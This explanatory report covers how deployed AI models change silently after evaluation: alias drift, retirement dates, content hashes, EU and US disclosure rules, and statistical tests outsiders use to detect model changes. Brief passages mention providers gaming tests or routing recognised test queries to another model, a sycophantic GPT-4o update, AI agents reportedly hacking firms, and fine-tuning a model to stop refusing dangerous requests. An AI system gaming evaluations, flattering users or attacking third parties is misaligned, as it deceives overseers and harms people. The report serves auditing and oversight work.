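In a criminal case, the chain of custody is the record showing that the sample a laboratory tested is the one the police collected. For AI models, it would be a link between the model a developer evaluated and the model it serves that outsiders can check. Abraham and Bucknall consider the chain complete if the evaluation names a unique version, customers can still access that version, and the developer describes the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. They found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

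GPT-5 is a good test because OpenAI documented it extensively, with a forty-page system card that gives safety scores by category for several variants. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of those scores:

1. The auditor finds the score in the card, under the name `gpt-5-thinking` or `gpt-5-main`. Each name refers to a variant of GPT-5, and the model behind it can change.
2. In the API, the auditor finds the dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot it tested, so the chain breaks here.
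3. Even if the auditor guesses correctly, the API's reply contains only a model name that OpenAI supplies. The auditor can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name are the ones OpenAI tested.
4. The auditor then looks for the content rules that applied to the tested model. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and do not refer to particular snapshots, so the auditor can't tell which edition applied.

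OpenAI could fix the second step by adding an identifier to the card. The third is harder to fix because it requires evidence of what the company's servers are running.

Anthropic has largely dealt with the second step. It gives its models fixed identifiers, and in the system card for Opus 4.7 it stated that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but readers can't treat those scores as measurements of the model Anthropic serves. At the third step, Anthropic's customers face the same problem as OpenAI's.

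An outsider could not tell from the documents whether a provider has served a different model from the one it tested, but none of this is evidence that any provider has done so. Outsiders could also test a model's outputs for signs of a change, though that has its own difficulties.

### Names that outlive models

Providers often move an alias to a new model, which Abraham and Bucknall call alias drift. Their main example is `deepseek-chat`, which had a new release about every two months. In 2024 DeepSeek combined its general and coding models into V2.5. For compatibility, it kept the separate aliases for those models, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder`, but pointed both to V2.5.

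Because DeepSeek published a version and date for each of these releases, they were not silent updates. However, a program that sends requests to `deepseek-chat` keeps working after each switch, so its owner may not notice that the model has changed.

In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would withdraw `deepseek-chat` on 24 July and asked customers to use `deepseek-v4-flash` or `deepseek-v4-pro` instead. These names contain a version number but don't identify one fixed model either. Around the end of July, DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash in its API to a version with the same architecture and size but new post-training. When V4-Pro had its general release in August, DeepSeek (2026) told developers that the model names were unchanged. By 13 November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was using the name `deepseek-flash`, which has no version number.

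DeepSeek's note on V4-Flash was still better than most. DeepSeek specified that only the post-training had changed and that the models in the app and on the website had stayed the same. A customer who noticed different answers would know to suspect the post-training, but would not know what data or rewards DeepSeek had used.

### Models that outlive their retirement

A model can also have different retirement dates on different services. *Model deprecations* records that Claude 3 Haiku left Anthropic's own API on 20 April 2026, after 60 days' notice. AWS Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired `command-r-03-2024` from its API in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice that reconciled the two dates.

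Anthropic warns customers that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates, so a statement that a model "is retired" is incomplete unless it names the service. These hosts may keep a model available for months after Anthropic retires it, which gives researchers a last chance to test it, though they need to check the host's filters and settings first. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but this does not give outsiders access to them.

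According to the same page, Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 removed three settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, including temperature. This will make outside checks harder, because testers often set temperature to zero to reduce random variation and more easily see whether a difference between two runs comes from a change in the model. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts instead, but prompts don't give testers comparable control over randomness.

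### How a content hash fixes a version

Replicate, a hosting service, offers the strongest link between a name and a model that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The string for a file containing only the word "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while the string for "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. The same file always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it.

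A hash can identify a package of software and weights, and changing one weight among billions produces a different hash. Replicate keeps old versions available, so someone who evaluates a model there in January can write down its hash and request the same version in June, whereas an alias may by then point to a different version.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other developers omit this link by choice, not because of a technical limitation. That seems right for services that run one package per request. A product like ChatGPT, which routes requests among several models, would have to publish several hashes and report which one applied to each answer. This is more work, but the router already selects a model for every request.

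The researchers also write that an evaluator with the hash can verify that Replicate is serving an identical copy. This slightly overstates what the hash proves, because the evaluator still relies on Replicate to run the package it names. Someone with their own copy can calculate its hash to confirm that the label is correct, but can't see what happened on the server. The researchers make the same objection to the model names in OpenAI's replies. A published hash still commits a company to one specific file, which a regulator or court with access to the company's archives could check years later.

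A hash also covers only what is in the package. All three faults behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 were in the software around the model, so a hash of Claude's weights would not have changed. In the invented example of Alder's April update, the new training examples, the brevity reward and the switch to 8-bit storage would change a hash of the weights, but the smaller reasoning budget and the deletion of a sentence from the system prompt would not.

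Alder could also include its prompts, filters and settings in the package. The hash would then change even when someone corrected a typing error, so customers would still need a written note to tell whether a change mattered.

The host scores on the Silent Updates Scorecard do not reflect Replicate's advantage. Six of the seven hosts, including Replicate, scored three out of four. On the relevant question, any permanent deployment identifier earns the same credit as a hash, even though customers cannot independently check an ordinary identifier.

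### Contracts that restrict testing

When the documents don't show which model a provider is serving, outsiders can rerun the published tests and compare the results. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that could restrict such testing. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

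The scorecard probably overstates the problem by counting both kinds of clause as restrictions. A university group that publishes a safety test is not building a rival product, and researchers regularly publish benchmarks of these companies' models. It would be more accurate to say that one provider explicitly restricts benchmarking and five leave some legal doubt. That doubt still matters to a small team that could lose access to the model it is studying.

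Companies enforce these clauses, at least against rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under one of them, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic, because OpenAI is its direct competitor.

Companies that disclose more don't necessarily allow more testing. Cohere had the highest percentage on the scorecard, but its restriction on testing was the most explicit of the nine. Together AI, the only host in the study that discloses how it quantizes each model, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing and rules on which changes should trigger disclosure.

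### Why developers withhold details

Developers most often cite trade secrets to justify withholding information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions in the transparency index. Google gave more specific reasons, telling Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods.

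Developers have serious reasons for withholding much of what a complete update record would contain. Reward weights and training examples are among the most useful things a competitor could learn. Security is a good reason to delay releasing some details of filters, because an attacker who knows which filter a company has just relaxed knows where to try first. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about training data, though they are less likely to acknowledge this one publicly.

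A commercial developer can still disclose almost everything the index covers. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. But IBM sells to businesses that want this information, and it said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost only about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by publishing its methods.

Security concerns don't always prevent disclosure. Eight of the 13 developers in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe these protections in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

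A provider may adjust its prompts, filters and routing much more often than it retrains a model. Customers who received a notice about every adjustment would soon stop reading the notices. A provider could publish a complete log in a form that software can search, and send notices only about important changes. Two of the nine providers in the scorecard already offer a machine-readable changelog.

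Deciding which changes are important is harder, because developers often don't know at the time. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update had improved GPT-4o's personality, and Anthropic had spent several weeks testing its instruction to write less before releasing it. If the companies had disclosed only the changes they considered risky, they might have omitted both. With a complete log, users who noticed a problem could have checked what had changed.

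None of these reasons explains why a developer would leave the name of the tested snapshot out of a system card. The name does not help competitors, and nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash. But a developer that ties its safety results to an exact version loses flexibility, because it must then repeat the tests after each significant change or admit that the published results describe an older model.

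## What records do laws and proposed standards require?

If Alder sold its assistant in the European Union, it would have to record some of the details missing from its one-line announcement. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document each model and keep the documentation up to date. Most of this documentation is for regulators and business customers, and the article does not require developers to keep old weights.

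### The EU's documentation duty

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two sets of documents that developers prepare. The set for authorities covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The set for "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own products, covers the model's intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

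A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under Measure 1.1 of its transparency chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update the documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model. They keep earlier editions until ten years after the model's release, regardless of when each edition was written. If a developer released a model in March 2026 and rewrote its documentation in March 2034, it would have to keep the old edition for only two more years.

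Signatories can use a standard Model Documentation Form. They give the model's name, the public versions the form covers, release dates and any evidence of authenticity, such as a hash for downloadable weights or a web address for a hosted service. If they built the model by modifying another company's model, they name the original and its version. They also describe the main stages of training, what the model is designed to optimise for, the reasons for key design choices, and the origin and amount of the data.

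This is much more than most developers publish, but less than the complete record in the Alder example. A general description of training could mention a brevity reward without revealing that its weight was 0.2. A web address shows where customers send their requests, but is only weak evidence of which model answers them. The form also describes the model, so Alder could delete a sentence from its system prompt without having to revise the form. Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties under the Code's safety and security chapter. For them, some changes outside the weights, such as access to new tools, can require an updated risk report.

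The public has no right to see the form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request items from it, and national authorities can ask the Office to do so for them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep trade secrets confidential. Downstream providers receive the parts intended for them and can ask for more, and they should normally get an answer within 14 days. They are entitled only to the latest edition, so they may have no earlier one to compare it with if they want to know what changed between two versions.

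An official investigating Alder in 2030 could therefore read how the company trained its April 2026 model but be unable to run it. The ten-year rule preserves documents, which help establish past behaviour if they contain test results. To restore the old system, Alder would need the weights, which it could have deleted on the day it retired the model.

Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 53. But adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

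### When a modified model counts as a new one

The Commission's guidelines treat modifications differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer modifies the model, all work after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 would require new documentation if it involved "relevant changes", but would not create a new model. Abraham and Bucknall object that such rules seldom tie words such as "relevant", "material" and "substantial" to any measurable change in behaviour.

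Another company that modifies the model may become the legal provider of a new one. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Other criteria apply when the computing power used for the original is unknown, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

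Suppose Alder's model has 200 billion weights and Alder trained it on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold for a modification is a third of the original model's training compute, or 10²⁵ operations. A legal software company that fine-tunes all the weights on 50 billion tokens of case law uses 6 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the original compute. It would have to train on more than eight trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

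Now suppose someone fine-tunes the same model on 1,000 short conversations, 1.5 million tokens in all, to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This takes less than a ten-millionth of the computing power used in the original training, far below the threshold, yet it could change the model's safety far more than the case law did. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a change.

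The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold and will still assess cases individually, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, so a full history of the model would be spread across several companies' files.

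### Enforcement and the delay to the high-risk rules

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

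The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms.

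These reports do not show how strictly the AI Office will check update records, and the office may lack the staff to check many. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's projected staffing and budget looked inadequate, and a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed a separate set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The delay does not change Article 53.

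High-risk systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt from the rules unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027, for example, has a reason to describe every later update as minor, and a detailed record of its updates could be used as evidence to end its exemption.

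### Approving a range of updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

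For example, a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might find 92% of cases. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each new version that still finds at least 92% of cases in a reserved test set and raises no more false alarms. Adding tumour detection would require a new application, however well it worked, because the plan covers only bleeding.

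The manufacturer has to define an acceptable result before seeing the results, so it can't accept a lower score afterwards. This works well for a device with one task and an agreed measure of success, but a chat assistant has neither. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o might well have satisfied a plan based on the company's own tests.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider planned and documented a change during the original assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would normally require a new assessment.

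### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new "frontier" model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

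SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been. Outsiders can read a company's test and complain if the company ignores it, but because each company writes its own, two could treat the same update differently. The law also does not require the record to include the parent checkpoint, the training data or the reward signals. The public can see this record, unlike the EU's, but it would explain much less about a change in behaviour.

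The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53, which is now a better guide to New York's treatment of modified models than the June 2025 text. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

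### Disclosure triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
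| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or the software that splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would close the largest gap in the EU rules. It would have covered two of the three Claude Code faults, but not the third, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because the list does not include software that manages the conversation history.

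The GPT-4o update changed the weights, so the provider would have had to disclose it only if it set off one of the other two triggers. A safety test that counts refusals would probably have missed the flattery. A drift test might have picked up the change in tone, but that would have required only new paperwork, not a new safety evaluation.

Disclosure also helps less if it appears where people are unlikely to look. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` and announced this in its changelog on 8 October 2026. The model's responses carried no notice of the switch, although an auditor running tests would most easily have seen one there.

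Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the numerical limits, which are difficult to set because test results vary by chance. Suppose a model refuses 8% of borderline requests, and a regulator draws 1,000 new requests for each test and sets the limit at a difference of one percentage point. Two tests of an unchanged model would exceed that limit about 41% of the time. With 10,000 requests per test, they would exceed it about 1% of the time.

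An average score can also stay the same when a model gets much worse in one category of question. For example, gains of one point in each of nine categories would offset a nine-point fall in the tenth. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes that companies test a hosted model before accepting an update, found in an exploratory trial that results for separate risk categories could show declines that the overall score did not. Separate limits for each category would catch more of these declines but would also produce more false alarms.

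A provider that knows the test can train its model to pass while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect this to prevent cheating completely. Rotating the questions also adds random variation that a fixed set would avoid. A provider might also recognise a test and send it to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid query patterns that would reveal the test.

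The three triggers would not be equally burdensome. A provider could log component changes automatically, since its engineers already have to enter them somewhere. Drift checks can also be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes one that uses a single output token per request and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it detects only that something has changed. Full safety evaluations are the main expense, so providers would have a strong interest in a high capability limit. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it would raise costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly.

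### Tests attached to research papers

Researchers could improve their own records without waiting for providers or legislators. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the conference should require a "drift-audit artifact" from any paper whose main claims rely heavily on a hosted model. The artefact would contain a small set of tests with predictable results, a machine-readable record of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the tests. The tests might check that the model still returns data in the right format, calls a tool correctly or refuses a certain request.

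Suppose a paper reports that a hosted model solves 70% of a set of logic puzzles. The researchers attach a script that sends the model 50 requests for an answer in a fixed format, and they record that 49 succeeded. A year later, someone who cannot reproduce the 70% runs the script, and only 30 requests succeed. The served system has almost certainly changed, so the failed reproduction is no longer good evidence that the researchers made a mistake.

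If 49 requests succeed again, the reader learns much less, because a model can keep its formatting while getting worse at puzzles. Researchers could include some of the puzzles, but 50 of them would give a margin of error of about ±13 points, so they would reveal only a large decline. Researchers could also choose tests that are unlikely to ever fail, which would make their results look more durable than they are. A reviewer could reasonably ask that at least some tests resemble the main experiment.

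The burden on researchers would be small, since most already have the prompts and code. The record of the model and settings may be the most useful part, because so few papers name the exact snapshot they used. It would still be useful after the provider shut the model down, when the script would return only an error.

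## Can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

Rerunning an old test is the obvious way to check a model for changes. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered each version as a separate snapshot, so customers could see that the models had changed, but not how.

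GPT-4 seemed to become much worse at mathematics and programming between March and June. When Chen and colleagues asked it whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Some users already suspected that OpenAI was degrading GPT-4 to save money, and they took the study as confirmation.

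### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected that reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The test contained only primes, so a model that answered "yes" every time would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases neither version did the calculation. In one answer, the March version listed every prime that might divide 19,997 and, without doing any division, stated that none of them did.

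Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test, and the fall in GPT-4's accuracy became smaller, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Guessing would score 50%, but a simple shortcut could explain the higher March score. The composites were drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 84%, nearly the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The June version may therefore have stopped using a shortcut, which is a much smaller change than losing the ability to test for primes.

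GPT-4's programming score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, as chat programs do to display it neatly, and the website that ran the tests rejected them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70% of the 50 problems, and the March version still solved 52%. GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

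Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt, but they still thought the changes mattered. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen about four-fifths of its working programs fail, even though the code inside the formatting marks had improved.

Average scores can also hide changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

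### Same system or different system?

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same model will differ. Chen and colleagues measured this on an opinion survey. When they ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions. For the June version, the figure was 7.0%. Between the two versions, answers differed on 27% of questions, far more than randomness would explain.

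Statisticians would treat this as a hypothesis test. The tester compares two sets of outputs, assuming at first that the same system produced both. If the observed difference would be very unlikely under that assumption, the tester rejects the assumption. The significance level is how often the test detects a change when there is none, and the power is how often it detects a real change of a given size.

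Suppose a model gives flattering answers to 10% of questions, and a tester wants to know whether an update has raised this to 15%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of answers needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

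Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. To catch a rise from 10% to 11%, the tester would need about 14,700 answers from each version. With only 100 answers from each, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but six rewordings of one question provide less information than six separate questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore treats each question and its rewordings as one unit. Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired tests.

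Kaplan also argues that a tester who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed. His set of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points, so a model's refusal rate on such requests could fall from 90% to 80% without the test showing a change.

### Comparing whole outputs

A tester would count a model's flattering answers only if they already suspected that its answers had become more flattering. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't require guessing what changed, because it compares all the text the two systems produce.

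1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles, and collects about ten continuations of each from the API and from a reference system.
2. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The software averages these counts within the API's outputs, within the reference outputs, and between the two sets. It adds the two "within" averages and subtracts twice the "between" average.
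4. The software shuffles all the outputs into two random groups and repeats the calculation, many times over. If the shuffled groups almost never give as large a distance as the real ones, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

Suppose continuations from the same system match at 12 positions on average, and continuations from different systems match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the API and the reference were identical, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

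In trials with known changes, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that people can identify its source later. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's outputs even on subjects unrelated to the new training data, which makes a change easier to detect but harder to interpret.

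In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one provider's version of an open-weight Llama model from Meta. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the original Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, disclosed that he co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.

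The test needs only ordinary text outputs and a reference to compare them with. For an open-weight model, the tester can produce the reference by running the published weights. For a closed model, the reference has to be an earlier sample from the same API. According to the comparison in *DiFR* (2025), some other tests require a trusted copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so customers of closed models can't use them. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance measure to the tools that a model chooses when it works as an agent.

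False alarms come mainly from differences in settings. A provider might serve the right weights at a different temperature (randomness setting) or with a default system prompt that customers can't see. To avoid these false alarms, *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that remain odd for the claimed model, since a different setting tends to shift all the responses together.

A false alarm can damage an honest company. *KBF* (2026) describes a test for catching resellers that substitute cheaper models. In a trial, the test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. That is encouraging, but a test that wrongly flagged 17% of unchanged models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 checks.

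### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and three colleagues, uses these numbers to detect changes to a model with one token of output per request.

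The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for a one-token reply and records the log probabilities of the five to twenty most likely tokens. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, because servers send requests to different chips and process several customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects rounding. The tester therefore repeats the request many times, averages each token's log probability, and runs a second round later. The test statistic is the average difference between the two rounds' averages. Shuffling the results between the rounds shows how large a difference chance would produce.

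For example, one token's log-probability might average −1.20 in the morning and −1.50 in the evening, while another's goes from −2.00 to −1.90. The test statistic is the average size of these changes, (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. If randomly shuffling the same readings between the morning and evening groups rarely gives a statistic above 0.02, the system has almost certainly changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, so they also alter its reply to "x". Log probabilities reveal far more about that reply than the chosen token does. If the probability of "The" falls from 41% to 40%, a tester can see the change in its log probability, whereas the word alone shows only that it was reasonably likely.

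Chauvin and his co-authors tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It could also reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing needed half the weights to be removed. All the methods had trouble with low-rank updates (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the existing weights. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

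The method's main drawback is that many endpoints don't return the log probabilities it needs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the working endpoints did. Providers can also make the method more expensive, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

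### Finding prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no log probabilities. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely output tokens are almost exactly tied.

A model gives each token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens A and B are far ahead of the rest, and A's score exceeds B's by g at temperature T, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose the two are tied, at 50% each, and an update raises A's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises to 50.5%, which nobody would notice, but at a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 88%. If A had started a full point ahead, its probability at the lower temperature would already have been almost 100%, and the update would have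 made no visible difference.

At low temperatures, therefore, a border input is extremely sensitive to small updates, while an ordinary prompt is almost useless for detecting them. A search finds border inputs fairly easily, even though exact ties should be extremely rare, because computers store scores with limited precision and server noise tips near-ties either way.

1. The tester sends a thousand or more very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that do not always get the same first token.
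2. The tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token comes up.
3. At every later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the replies with the record. If prompts that used to get two different replies now consistently get one, the model has probably changed.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a border input with two equally likely replies will give the same reply three times in a row 25% of the time. Five such prompts will all do so only about once in a thousand tests.

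The table compares the three methods. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a slightly altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Chauvin and colleagues tested border inputs on more models and a wider range of changes than the log probability study did, so small differences between the scores mean little.

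| Method | Access needed | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Detection score | Main sources of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text outputs and a reference sample | $146 | 0.67 | Sampling settings, hidden system prompts |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | Changes of hardware or server software |
| Border inputs | One token of text, at or near temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 | Chance in small samples, changes of hardware or server software |

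A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on only 78% of them, and for some of these the tester had to pay for extra reasoning tokens. Testing with border inputs can't work where a provider hides the start of a model's reasoning, or where customers can't lower the temperature. After detecting a change, the tester may have to search for new border inputs.

All three methods work best when a change affects every request. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a fault raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 15% in only 16% of requests, the overall share would be 10.8%. A tester counting flattering answers would then need to check about 23,000 answers from each period, instead of the 680 needed if the fault affected every request.

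### What hourly monitoring found

Cheap methods let outsiders monitor many models continuously, but false alarms accumulate with repeated testing. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of measurements departs from its earlier pattern, which requires stricter rules than a single test.

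In the largest field study, Chauvin and his co-authors used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers. They sampled each endpoint every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next and flagged a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers.

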